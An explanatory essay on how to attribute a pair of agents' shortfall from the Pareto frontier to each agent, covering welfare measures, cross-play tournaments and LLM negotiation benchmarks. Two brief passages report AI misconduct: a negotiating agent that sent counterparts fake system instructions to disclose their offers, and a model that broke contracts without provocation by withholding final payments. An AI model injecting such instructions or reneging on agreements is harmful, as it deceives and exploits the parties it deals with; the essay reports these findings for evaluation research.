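# Attributing a Pair's Distance from the Pareto Frontier to Individual Agents

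## What a pair loses, and why the loss does not point to one agent

Two agents sometimes reach an outcome when another would have been better for both. For example, two purchasing programs may sign a contract when a different one would have earned both firms more, or two delivery robots may stand at a doorway, each waiting for the other. Economists call such an outcome Pareto-inefficient and have several ways to measure the inefficiency. It is harder to say which agent accounts for it, because the outcome depends on how the agents' behaviour fits together, and an agent that does badly with one partner may do well with another. Anyone who wants to repair the loss, or hold somebody liable for it, still needs some answer about the individual agents.

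A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number for how good the outcome is for that player, in profit, points or anything else the evaluator can measure. Longer interactions also need a state that changes as the players act. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formalism, the Markov game, in which the current state and the joint action determine the probability of each next state, and every agent has its own reward function.

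A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) define it as a map from the agent's history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. They imagine two companies that each train a policy separately and then release it into a shared environment. The two policies jointly determine the expected payoffs, so neither has a payoff of its own. This is the main reason attribution is difficult.

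An outcome is feasible if some pair of policies produces it. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes in which no agent can gain without another losing. Welfare here is the sum of the two agents' payoffs. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, use the average instead, which ranks outcomes in the same order. They also distinguish the payoffs that software agents pursue from the payoffs of the people who delegated to them. An evaluator has to decide early which set to count. The shortfall is how far the pair's outcome lies below the frontier, or below the best feasible welfare.

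### Three small games

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both choose stag, they catch one and each receives 5. A hunter who chooses hare receives 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone receives 0. Both prefer Stag/Stag to every other outcome, but a hunter who doubts that the other will choose stag does better by choosing hare.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators receive 3 each and two defectors receive 1 each. If only one agent defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. Each agent receives more by defecting, whether its partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so two agents that each follow their own interest receive 1 each when they could have received 3 each.

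In the third game, a clash of conventions, two agents divide 5 units. One rule gives agent 1 three units and agent 2 two, and the other gives agent 1 two and agent 2 three. Each agent accepts only its own rule, and if the rules differ, both receive 0. These are the payoffs of Bach or Stravinsky, a game discussed by Stastny and colleagues in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither agent gains from a mismatch.

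Mismatches still happen. Stastny and colleagues trained policies with LOLA, a learning method that takes the partner's learning into account, and then paired policies from separate training runs. The new pairs cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they often failed to coordinate in a repeated, asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of 4,1 under one convention and 2,2 under the other. Separate runs of that game had settled on different efficient outcomes, and each policy had worked well with its original training partner.

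### Two measures that disagree

Lost welfare compares sums. If Wmax is the highest welfare that any pair of policies can reach, and the pair received u₁ and u₂, then it lost

L = Wmax − (u₁ + u₂).

Sourbut and colleagues call this quantity welfare regret. Computed on the agents' own payoffs, it measures how far they failed to cooperate. It can also be computed on the principals' payoffs, where it measures how much the principals lost through that failure and any misalignment.

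The largest equal gain is the most by which both agents could still have done better at once:

G = the maximum, over all feasible outcomes (v₁, v₂), of the smaller of v₁ − u₁ and v₂ − u₂.

*PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, contains an expression of the same form as G. Each party's gain from an outcome is its payoff minus its fallback payoff, which is what it would get if talks failed. The expression equals the largest value, across all outcomes, of the smallest gain any party makes. If that value is zero or less, no deal can leave every party better off than walking away. Replacing the fallback payoffs with the payoffs the pair actually received gives G.

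| Game | Choices of agents 1 and 2 | Payoffs | Welfare lost (L) | Largest equal gain (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Stag, Stag | 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | Hare, Hare | 2, 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | Stag, Hare | 0, 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate, Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect, Defect | 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate, Defect | 0, 5 | 1 | 0 |
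| Clash of conventions | Same rule | 3, 2 or 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Clash of conventions | Different rules | 0, 0 | 5 | 2 |

Mutual defection loses 4 on the first measure, total welfare, and 2 on the second, G. One-sided defection loses 1 and 0. The zero is correct because no feasible outcome leaves the defector with 5 and gives the cooperator more than 0, so (0, 5) lies on the Pareto frontier even though one agent has exploited the other. An evaluator who screens only for Pareto-inefficiency will not flag this pair. In the Stag Hunt, the mismatch loses 8 in welfare and Hare/Hare loses 6, but G is 3 for both, because a hare hunter gets 2 in either case and could get at most 5.

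G = 0 means only that the two agents cannot both gain. One might still be able to gain without the other losing, in which case the outcome is off the frontier. No outcome in the table is like this, but larger games have many.

Both measures depend on what counts as feasible. If the two agents in the clash can choose between the rules with a coin toss they both see, each expects 2.5, and G at the mismatch rises from 2 to 2.5. Side payments matter more. If agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma could pay each other, the pair at 0,5 could move to mutual cooperation, with the exploited agent handing over 2.5 of its 3, for final payoffs of 0.5 and 5.5. Both would gain, so the exploitative outcome would no longer be on the frontier. With unlimited side payments, G is always half of L, so the two measures no longer disagree. Most price negotiations are close to that situation, but most games on a grid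 are not.

Another measure is the distance from the agreed contract to the nearest Pareto-efficient one. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) computed it in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, where language models negotiated the purchase of a car over ten terms. They rescaled each side's payoff so that 0 was the walk-away point and 1 was the side's ideal. The distance averaged 0.084 when neither side had information about the other's preferences and 0.053 when both did. The losses may be small, but these distances don't show how much both sides could have gained, because the nearest efficient contract isn't necessarily better for both.

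The choice of welfare function matters even when a pair's outcome is Pareto-efficient. In the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky game, 4,1 and 2,2 are both Pareto-efficient. The sum of payoffs is higher at 4,1, but the worse-off agent's payoff is higher at 2,2, so each outcome falls short by 1 under one of these two welfare functions. Stastny and colleagues concluded that no single welfare function should be used to score cooperation in such games. For each welfare function under consideration, they compute the fraction of the possible improvement over complete failure that the pair achieved. They take the highest fraction as the score, so a pair that does perfectly under any of these functions scores 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that if agents are fully capable and each shares its own principal's preferences, the result lies on the principals' Pareto frontier but need not maximise the principals'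 welfare, since the agents may give the parties different weights.

The welfare loss also depends on the units of each agent's payoffs. Doubling agent 1's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not change its preferences, but it raises the welfare lost to mutual defection from 4 to 7 and makes agent 1's exploitation of agent 2 the outcome with the highest welfare. An evaluator therefore has to fix the payoff scales before comparing anything. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation benchmark, treats raw utility as a secondary metric because it varies with each scenario's price scale.

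### Finding the frontier

In a game with four cells, anyone can read off the frontier. A contract with ten terms requires some computation.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) could calculate the best joint surplus exactly in *From Chats to Markets*. In their benchmark, AgenticPay, language models bargain over a price and other terms, such as delivery time or returns. The price is subtracted from the buyer's payoff and added to the seller's, so it cancels from the sum. The rest of the sum is linear in each continuous term, so the best value for that term is at one end of its permitted range. For each discrete term, the best choice is the option with the highest combined value. Suppose a buyer values a phone at 100, the seller can supply it for 60, and a warranty is worth 15 to the buyer and costs the seller 5. The best joint surplus is 50. Leaving out the warranty reduces it to 40, whatever the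 price.

Agreements in AgenticPay captured on average between 57% (InternVL3-38B) and 67% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of the maximum, leaving 33 to 43% unclaimed. In tasks with several buyers or sellers, the maximum is based on the best possible pair, so part of the gap may come from dealing with the wrong partner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier in 21.2% of its agreements and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, but many of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided, like the 0,5 outcome. The two models were nearly level on agreements that were both efficient and balanced, at 8.5% and 8.1%.

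Where no formula for the frontier exists, an evaluator can trace it point by point. The evaluator sets a minimum payoff for one party, searches for the contract that gives the other party the most while meeting that minimum, then repeats the search with a different minimum. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer and a supplier negotiate an eleven-week delivery contract while ingredient prices, spoilage and delivery losses may vary at random. It also requires that the parties be able to keep the contract with a probability of at least 95%. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) traces the frontier with a linear programme, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

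The ContractSim results include three frontiers, and the same agreement has a different shortfall against each. The first covers contracts without contingency clauses, which are terms for what happens if, for instance, a delivery falls short. The second covers contracts with such clauses, which can reach higher payoffs. The third consists of the contracts that a simple rule of gradual concession reaches when each side keeps its information private. The first two assume that both parties disclose everything honestly, and Sajja and colleagues treat them as upper bounds because self-interested negotiators with private information generally cannot reach them. Part of the shortfall against these two frontiers may therefore be impossible for any pair of agents to avoid, and it would be odd to attribute that part to the two being tested. This objection applies less to the third frontier, and the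 language models tended to fall short of that one as well. In one highly random environment, only 3 of 9 pairings of current models negotiated contracts that left both parties better off than no deal.

Sometimes the evaluator can neither solve for the frontier nor trace it, and uses the best outcome found so far instead. That outcome cannot exceed the best feasible one, so the measured shortfall is only a lower bound on the true shortfall, and it can be too low to be useful. An evaluator who has only observed hare hunters would record 4 as the best welfare and 0 as the shortfall of Hare/Hare, when the true shortfall is 6. Sourbut and colleagues note that if the agents' capabilities never vary, the data may never contain the better outcomes that the comparison needs. Randomness can also make the measured shortfall too large, because the best of a thousand runs may exceed the expected payoff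 of any pair of policies. The comparison should therefore be between averages over repeated runs of each pair, though the highest of many noisy averages will still tend to be too high.

An upper bound on a pair's shortfall is sometimes easy to compute. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish the maximal welfare, which is the highest that any outcome reaches, from the ideal welfare, which is the sum of each player's best payoff, even if no single outcome gives all players their best. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximal welfare is 6 and the ideal is 10. Computing the ideal requires only each agent's best payoff, and the true shortfall cannot exceed the distance to it. That distance should not be used as the measure of the shortfall, though, because two agents that cooperate perfectly in the Prisoner's Dilemma are still 4 below the ideal, and the rules of the game allow no better total.

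### One number for two agents

Even if the measurement is perfect and two hare hunters have lost exactly 6, we can't tell how much of the loss to attribute to each agent. Their shares must add up to 6, which gives one equation with two unknowns. Shares of 6 and 0 satisfy it, as do 3 and 3, or 0 and 6. Watching the same two agents hunt a thousand more times would not add a second equation. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the shares, and this problem runs through the whole subject.

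Quite different agents can produce the same 6. One example is a stubborn agent that hunts hare whatever its partner does and an adaptive agent that predicts its partner's move and matches it.

- If agent 1 is stubborn and agent 2 adaptive, a stag hunter in agent 1's place would have brought the pair to 5,5. A stag hunter in agent 2's place would have gone home with 0.
- If agent 1 is adaptive and agent 2 stubborn, the conclusion turns round.
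- If both are stubborn, no stag hunter in a single place helps, and the pair reaches 5,5 only if both change.

All of these pairs leave the same record: Hare, Hare, 2, 2.

Researchers in multi-agent learning call a version of this the credit assignment problem. Du and colleagues explain that when a team shares a single reward, one agent may take the action that earns it while another acts unhelpfully, and the reward does not distinguish between them. Over time some agents may become complacent, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

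When agents have different interests, their separate payoffs show which one bore a loss, but not which one caused it. In the mismatched Stag Hunt, the agent that gets 0 is the one that played its part in the best outcome, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is the cooperator. Liu and colleagues report separate buyer and seller scores for every model in AgenticPay. These scores describe how the two sides split what they had, but they don't show which side caused the loss of the missing third. Attribution is even harder in the main results, because the same model plays both roles and the total is a property of that model paired with itself.

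The car negotiations show how payoffs can mislead. Cosentino and colleagues gave only the seller a ranked summary of the buyer's priorities. Compared with negotiations in which neither side had such a summary, the buyer's average payoff rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The turn-by-turn data suggest that this happened because the sellers moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted and obtained little in return. Someone who saw only the payoffs would probably conclude that the buyers had bargained better. Cosentino and colleagues warn that outcome metrics alone "are easy to over-interpret". Agents can also behave very differently and produce similar total surplus, as *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found when it compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which update explicit probabilities as they trade. The Bayesian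 agents pushed hard and rejected many offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers.

To divide a pair's loss between its two agents, the evaluator needs either further runs or an assumption. The further runs could give an agent other partners or replace it with another policy. Sourbut and colleagues, who distinguish what agents can do individually from what they can do collectively, found that observations of agents acting together cannot show how well each would do alone. Their own estimates need data on agents acting together and alone, and also assume that no payoff is negative. The evaluator could assume that each agent's share of the loss stays the same with every partner, or adopt a rule for dividing the loss, such as half each. Some of these assumptions are reasonable, but the evaluator should still state them because data from the single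 pair cannot test them.

### Disposition, responsibility and remedy

Some disputes over attribution persist because people use one score to answer three different questions. The first is what disposition the agent has, meaning how it behaves across many partners and situations. The answer depends on which partners the evaluator includes. The second is how responsible the agent is for a particular outcome. Answering it requires a standard for comparison, either what the agent ought to have done or what would have happened with something else in its place. The third is which agent somebody should change to improve future outcomes. The answer depends on which replacements are available, what they cost, and whose payoff counts.

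An agent can have a bad disposition even when its pair loses no joint welfare. In ContractSim, GPT-5.6 Sol in the role of customer broke its contract, without provocation, in 90% of games against a supplier that kept its side as long as the customer did. Typically it withheld the last payment once all the goods had arrived. This is a serious finding about the agent, but withholding the payment doesn't reduce joint welfare, because a payment only moves money from one party to the other. An evaluator who ranked agents by the welfare their pairs lost would therefore miss this conduct.

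Two agents that always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma have the same disposition, so there is no ground for holding one more responsible than the other. If we try to remedy the loss by making agent 1 a cooperator, the payoffs go from 1,1 to 0,5. Welfare rises from 2 to 5, which recovers 3 of the 4 lost units, and the largest equal gain falls from 2 to 0, so by that measure no loss remains. But agent 1 is now worse off, and its owner would have good reason to refuse the change. Choosing remedies by minimising the distance to the frontier will therefore sometimes mean recommending that one party let itself be exploited.

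In the clash of conventions, changing either agent's rule recovers all 5 units. The better agent to change is probably the one that is easier to modify, but this doesn't mean it is at fault, because each agent does as well as anyone could with a partner that shares its rule. Software can mistake a difference in conventions for a fault. Stastny and colleagues also tested a policy based on tit-for-tat, which cooperates until it detects a defection and then punishes, in a game where two agents collect coins on a grid. Some coins require both agents to arrive together and benefit one of them more than the other. Under a conception of welfare that includes equality, the disadvantaged agent could take a few coins alone as compensation. The punishing agent, trained on a different conception of welfare, classified some of these moves as defection and retaliated, although its partner was following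 its own impartial standard.

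## Testing each agent with many partners

When a stubborn hare hunter and an adaptive agent both end up hunting hare, the record doesn't show which is which. Pairing each with a stag hunter would tell them apart, because only the adaptive agent would switch to stag. Cross-play applies this idea by pairing agents with partners that had no part in their training or design. Usually the evaluator pairs every agent with every other and enters the results in a table with one cell for each pair.

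Suppose four agents play the Stag Hunt. Stag always hunts stag, and Hare always hunts hare. Bold and Cautious both recognise a partner that always makes the same choice, and they match that choice. With any other partner, Bold hunts stag and Cautious hunts hare. Each cell gives the welfare a pair loses, and the last two columns give each agent's averages over the three other agents.

| | Stag | Hare | Bold | Cautious | Average loss with the others | Average own payoff with the others |
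|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Hare | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 | 2.00 |
| Bold | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 4.67 | 2.33 |
| Cautious | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4.67 | 3.00 |

Every pair that includes Hare loses at least 6. Stag's pairs lose nothing unless the partner is Hare. But when Bold and Cautious are paired with each other, Bold hunts stag alone and the pair loses 8.

### Setting up the runs

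The evaluator should choose the partners before seeing any results, because adding or removing one partner can change the agents' ranking. Removing Cautious from the table would lower Bold's average loss to 3 and raise Stag's to 4, which would move Bold ahead of Stag.

Most real interactions also have roles, such as buyer and seller, and one role may be easier than the other. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), flagship models acting as buyers exploited sellers who were impatient for a deal, while weaker models did not. A model that always bought from impatient sellers would look better than one that always played the impatient seller, so each pair should play both role assignments. NegotiateBench, where language models write negotiation programs that then compete, also gives every program the same randomly generated cases, so no program benefits from easier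 ones. Swapping roles doubles the number of runs, and an evaluator who knows that an agent will only ever buy may prefer to use those runs to test more partners. Results for the two roles should stay separate at first, because an agent that loses a lot as seller and nothing as buyer has a different problem from one that loses a little in both roles.

Whether to also test an agent with a copy of itself, known as self-play, depends on where the agent will be used. Two firms may well buy the same negotiating agent, so self-play can be a realistic test. But a copy shares all of the agent's conventions, so self-play is a poor guide to how the agent does with other partners. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) gives results from a 2018 contest in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which the players share a score of up to 25. The winning program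 scored 20.57 with copies of itself, and the runner-up scored 17.52. With a mixed set of partners they scored 13.28 and 12.85, which reduced the gap from 3.05 points to 0.43.

In the Stag Hunt table, Bold and Cautious tie at 4.67 when self-play is excluded, but Bold averages 3.5 and Cautious 5 when it is included. Reporting self-play separately is therefore safer. *PieArena* does this by treating mirror-play (a model against itself), cross-play and play against people as three regimes.

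For every run, the evaluator should record both payoffs as well as the shortfall. Bold and Cautious have the same average shortfall, but Cautious receives 3 on average and Bold only 2.33, because Bold gets nothing when they meet. Adding the two payoffs together would hide how they were divided. For example, in the *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a long-running series of tournaments, people at a conference negotiated against software, and a display bug showed the agent's utility as the human's. The stored data were correct, and the organisers referred users to the welfare field, which adds the two utilities. The bug did not affect that sum, but users could not tell from it what each side had received.

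Recording how each loss arose also helps, because two agents with the same total loss could need different repairs if one walks away too often and the other agrees to poor terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* divides the lost surplus into failed talks, deals it classes as irrational, and agreements on the wrong quantities. With private information of the "low" type, the losses were 1.76, 0.71 and 1.78 percentage points of the best possible surplus, respectively.

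### Who the partners are

The easiest partners to find for an agent are the other entries in a contest. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues organised. Participants from over 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then met in more than 180,000 negotiations. About 64,000 of these were in a preliminary round, where agents negotiated the price of a table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each scenario had 38,612 negotiations, or 197 × 196, so each pair met twice per scenario, presumably once in each role.

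The agents differed greatly in how often they reached a deal, from 39% to 87% of the time in the rental scenario. The organisers had a language model rate each prompt for warmth and dominance, and found that warmer agents did better on every main measure, including the value they created jointly with their counterparts. Much of this advantage seems to come from reaching more deals. Walsh quotes Curhan's explanation in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth kept counterparts engaged and made a deal more likely. Since an impasse creates no value, an agent that reaches more deals will have a higher average joint value even if its deals are no better than other agents' deals.

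Dominant agents earned more for themselves when they reached a deal, but created less value with their counterparts. Partners often walked away from an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics, so it struggled to claim value. The participants chose their own prompts, so these findings are only associations, and other features of a warm prompt could account for some of the difference.

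Rivals are varied, and their designers want them to do well, but they also share weaknesses. All the agents in the competition ran on the same model. One of the best at claiming value, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from the opening one to the last, and many evidently complied. Its high score therefore depends partly on which other agents entered, because it would lose that advantage with partners that ignored such messages.

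Scripted partners avoid this problem because they stay the same. Two agents tested a year apart can face identical partners, and the evaluator knows exactly what each partner would have done in response to a better move. *TERMS-Bench* also avoids contests between language models, and uses the simulated environment to check what an agent did. However, designers may tune their agents to a script they know. Canaan and colleagues point out that keeping the scripts secret prevents this but makes results hard for others to reproduce. They prefer generating a new and varied set of partners each time.

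Canaan and colleagues' generator searched for Hanabi players that differed in how often they gave hints and how sure they had to be before playing a card. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on hints. The search covered 400 combinations of the two traits and found an agent with a score above zero for 326 of them. The researchers then ran 400 games for each of the 326 × 326 pairings, about 43 million in all. The agents averaged 8.20 with copies of themselves and 6.64 across all pairings.

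The strong agents' scores fell most when they changed partners. The best one scored 20.51 with its copy and 12.47 on average across the population. Many weak agents scored higher with the population than with their copies. One that gave a hint on fewer than a fifth of its opportunities scored 1.42 with its copy and 7.80 with the population. Agents that rarely gave hints would have seemed useless from self-play alone, yet they were the best available partners for ten others, most of which tended to play cards even when their information showed the cards were wrong. Canaan and colleagues suspect that these reckless partners did less damage when they had less information.

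Both Hanabi players receive the same score, so neither can gain at the other's expense. In a game with separate payoffs, a weak agent might also do better with unfamiliar partners because it exploits them, so the joint result would have to be checked separately.

Independently trained copies help identify conventions that an agent shares only with its training partner, as the LOLA policies did in the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky game. Canaan and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which reinforcement learning agents scored 20 to 22 in Hanabi with themselves but 0 to 5 with one another. Separate training does not always produce incompatible partners, however. Canaan and colleagues' own agents with the same two traits, but from separate runs of the generator, averaged 8.07 together and 8.10 in self-play, even though they chose the same action in only 58% of situations. These agents all chose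 from the same 135 hand-written rules, which probably limited the private conventions they could develop.

### Partners that the designers have not seen

Held-out partners test whether an agent can cooperate with someone its designers could not prepare for. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a contest built around this test. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of text-based scenario, such as haggling over fruit and organising a strike. All the agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code around it. The teams practised with published scenarios and background partners, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios.

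Each agent took part in two modes. In resident mode, most of the group ran the submitted agent and a minority ran a background policy, while in visitor mode the proportions were reversed. Visitor mode is more useful for attribution because the other agents stay largely the same from one submission to the next, so differences in the result can be attributed to the visitor. A result in resident mode depends heavily on how well the agent works with copies of itself. An agent could maintain a good convention as a resident and still fail to adopt other agents' convention as a visitor.

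The organisers ranked the agents with Elo, the rating system used in chess, because the scenarios had random settings that made raw scores hard to compare. The top five agents (one passage of the paper says six) then played each other to decide the winner. Elo normally uses only which competitor did better, not by how much, so an Elo rating can't stand in for an average shortfall. Smith and colleagues also tried several other ranking methods, and the same three agents ranked highest each time.

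The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the theoretical maximum, and only five did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues think this may be a sign of overfitting. If so, testing with only the practice partners would have overstated how well these agents cooperate.

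People are the most expensive partners to test with, but for many agents they are the ones that matter. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested six agents with both people and software partners. The agents negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each side could score up to 10 points, and both got 0 if they failed to agree. Three agents had a selfish reward, equal to their own points. The other three had a fair reward, which subtracts 0.75 points for every point of difference between the two sides. Within each group, one agent trained with a model that imitated human negotiators, one with a selfish agent and one with a fair agent.

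Chawla and colleagues collected 388 conversations for every pair of agents. The selfish agents that had trained with the imitator or with a fair partner tended to exploit the fair agents. When these selfish agents met equally selfish partners, neither side conceded, and many conversations reached the limit of 20 utterances without a deal. The selfish agent that had trained with a selfish partner did well for itself and for most of its partners. It had learned that an uncompromising partner leaves both sides with 0.

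About 100 people also negotiated with each agent:

| Agent's reward | Training partner | No deal | Joint points, all conversations | Joint points, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 19.8% | 10.28 | 12.82 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 9.79 | 12.96 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 12.09 | 13.39 |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.2% | 11.71 | 12.35 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 11.91 | 12.67 |
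| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.2% | 11.39 | 12.01 |

The first two selfish agents have the lowest joint totals because people walked away from them. The deals they did complete were worth slightly more than those of the fair agents. This weakness did not show up in training with the imitator. About 80% of the human conversations the imitator learned from had ended in agreement, so it accepted almost anything, and greedy agents scored very well with it. Chawla and colleagues warn that high scores with the imitator reflect its reluctance to walk away. Evaluators who use a simulated person as a partner should therefore check how often real people would have refused the same offers. They also need a separate test of whether a ranking among software agents holds for people.

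### How many runs are enough

An average over partners has two sources of error. The same pair may get different results on different days, and another selection of partners might have treated the agent differently. If an agent meets m partners at random from a larger population, with k runs for each, the standard error of its average is roughly given by

SE² = s²(partners)/m + s²(runs)/(m × k),

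where s(partners) is the standard deviation of the true pair averages and s(runs) is the standard deviation between runs of one pair. More runs shrink only the second term. Stag's losses with its three partners are 8, 0 and 0, and they never vary, so a million further runs would change nothing. If the three partners are a sample from a larger population, the standard error is 2.67, as large as the average itself. Only more partners would reduce it. If these three are the only partners Stag will ever meet, there is no sampling error at all.

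In the competition with 197 agents, the organisers estimated in advance that about 200 negotiations per agent would give stable rankings. Each agent had 392 per scenario, and the later data supported the estimate. But they checked stability by plotting the top three agents, and the middle of a ranking, where scores are closer together, may well need more negotiations.

ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results* show that 24 results per agent can be too few to separate agents with similar averages. On a scale that runs up to 10,000, the agents in 22nd and 23rd place average 3,646 and 3,521, with standard deviations of 4,833 and 4,290. The standard errors are therefore about 990 and 880, several times the 125-point difference between the two averages. An average can also be unrepresentative of individual negotiations. The last-place agent averages 2,500, but its figures are consistent with six results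 of 10,000 and eighteen of 0, in which case none of its negotiations ended near that average.

Results for current models often rest on even less data. Sajja and Zimmermann averaged three contracts for each pairing of language models in ContractSim. Several pairings landed on or close to the exact frontier in the environment with no randomness, but results were poor in the highly random one. Three contracts per pairing are enough to detect a gap that large, but too few to rank the models finely. PieArena is more open about this problem and reports an uncertainty for each model's position on its leaderboards. Its rankings also don't depend on the order of the matches, unlike those from ordinary Elo updates.

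### What an agent's average shows

If Lᵢⱼ is the welfare that agents i and j lose together, agent i's average shortfall over m partners is

L̄ᵢ = (Lᵢ₁ + Lᵢ₂ + … + Lᵢₘ)/m.

This estimates how much a pair will lose if agent i meets another partner from the same population. Somebody choosing an agent for such an environment can use it directly. For example, pairs with Hare lose 4 more on average than pairs with Stag. The estimate is also evidence about the agent's disposition, because a loss that recurs with many different partners is unlikely to be the fault of all of them.

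A complete round robin makes the comparison between agents fairer. The organisers of the 197-agent competition relied on this when they studied warmth, since every agent met the whole field and none could do well just by drawing friendly opponents. The only flaw is that no agent meets itself. This hardly matters with 197 agents, but it does with four, because Hare is the worst partner in the table and every agent except Hare is paired with it.

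An agent's average is still not its share of any one pair's shortfall. Stag and Bold lose nothing together, yet their averages add to 7.33. Bold and Cautious lose 8, and their averages add to 9.33. The sums don't match the pairs' losses because each pair's loss enters both agents' averages in full. The same limit applies to an agent's average distance from the Pareto frontier, which an evaluator can calculate from any tournament with known utility functions. If that average covers only completed agreements, an agent can improve it by walking away from every difficult negotiation.

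Scaling the averages so that they add up to the pair's loss does not solve the problem. Stag and Hare lose 8 together, and dividing that in proportion to their averages would assign 2.29 to Stag and 5.71 to Hare. But Stag's average is above zero only because of its result with Hare, so the only evidence against Stag is the loss being divided. If the evaluator leaves that result out of both averages, Stag's is 0 and Hare's is 6, and the whole 8 goes to Hare. Even then, the evaluator is assuming that losses with other partners are the right basis for dividing this one.

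That assumption is hardest to defend for Bold and Cautious. Both do perfectly with Stag and both lose 6 with Hare, and nothing in those four results suggests that they would lose 8 with each other. That loss comes from the clash between their defaults, but it raises both agents' average losses as though each would cause part of it with any partner.

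## Separating agent effects from pair effects

An evaluator who doesn't want the clash between Bold and Cautious to count against each of them can split every pair's shortfall into parts. One part follows each agent from partner to partner, and another belongs to the pair alone. The simplest model adds them up:

Lᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + aⱼ + pᵢⱼ.

Lᵢⱼ is the pair's lost welfare, as before, and m is its mean over all pairs. The agent effect aᵢ is the amount that agent i adds to its pairs' losses, compared with the other agents in the population. The pair effect pᵢⱼ is the part of Lᵢⱼ that the mean and the two agent effects don't explain. It is negative when two agents do better together than their results with others would suggest.

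The equation alone does not determine m and the agent effects, because raising m by 2 and lowering every agent effect by 1 would leave each pair's total unchanged. The usual convention is therefore to make the agent effects sum to zero. Least squares then chooses the effects that minimize the sum of the squared pair effects, which makes each agent's pair effects sum to zero as well.

### Estimating the effects from a round robin

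Suppose n agents each meet every other agent, and none meets a copy of itself. Agent i's average shortfall contains m, its own effect, and the average effect of its partners. Since all the agent effects sum to zero, those of its n − 1 partners sum to −aᵢ. Its pair effects cancel. So

L̄ᵢ = m + aᵢ − aᵢ/(n − 1) = m + aᵢ(n − 2)/(n − 1),

and solving for aᵢ gives

aᵢ = (n − 1)/(n − 2) × (L̄ᵢ − m).

No agent is paired with itself, which makes a bad agent's raw average look better than it should, and the factor corrects for this. It is 1.5 with four agents and about 1.005 with 197, the number in the AI negotiation competition.

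For example, suppose four agents, P, Q, R and T, form six pairs with a mean shortfall of 6. The agents' average shortfalls are 4, 4, 7.33 and 8.67, so their effects are −3, −3, +2 and +4.

| Pair | Shortfall | Mean plus agent effects | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2 | 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 | +2 |
| P and R | 4 | 6 − 3 + 2 = 5 | −1 |
| P and T | 6 | 6 − 3 + 4 = 7 | −1 |
| Q and R | 4 | 6 − 3 + 2 = 5 | −1 |
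| Q and T | 6 | 6 − 3 + 4 = 7 | −1 |
| R and T | 14 | 6 + 2 + 4 = 12 | +2 |

The loss of 14 between R and T is the sum of the mean (6), R's effect (2), T's effect (4) and the pair effect (2). Only the two agent effects, which total 6, are attributed to individual agents. An evaluator could also divide the mean equally, which would attribute 5 to R and 7 to T and leave the pair effect unassigned, but the data do not require an equal split.

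The squared distances of the shortfalls from their mean add up to 88. The squared pair effects add up to 12, so the agent effects account for the other 76, or 86%. A high percentage is weaker evidence that the losses follow the agents when the table is small, because the model can fit a small table closely whatever the cause of the losses. Of the six numbers in this table, the mean uses one and the agent effects use three, which leaves two for estimating pair effects. With three agents, none would be left, and the model would fit any table perfectly. Even with four agents, if the table were filled with random draws from a normal distribution, the agent effects would account for 60% of the squared variation on average.

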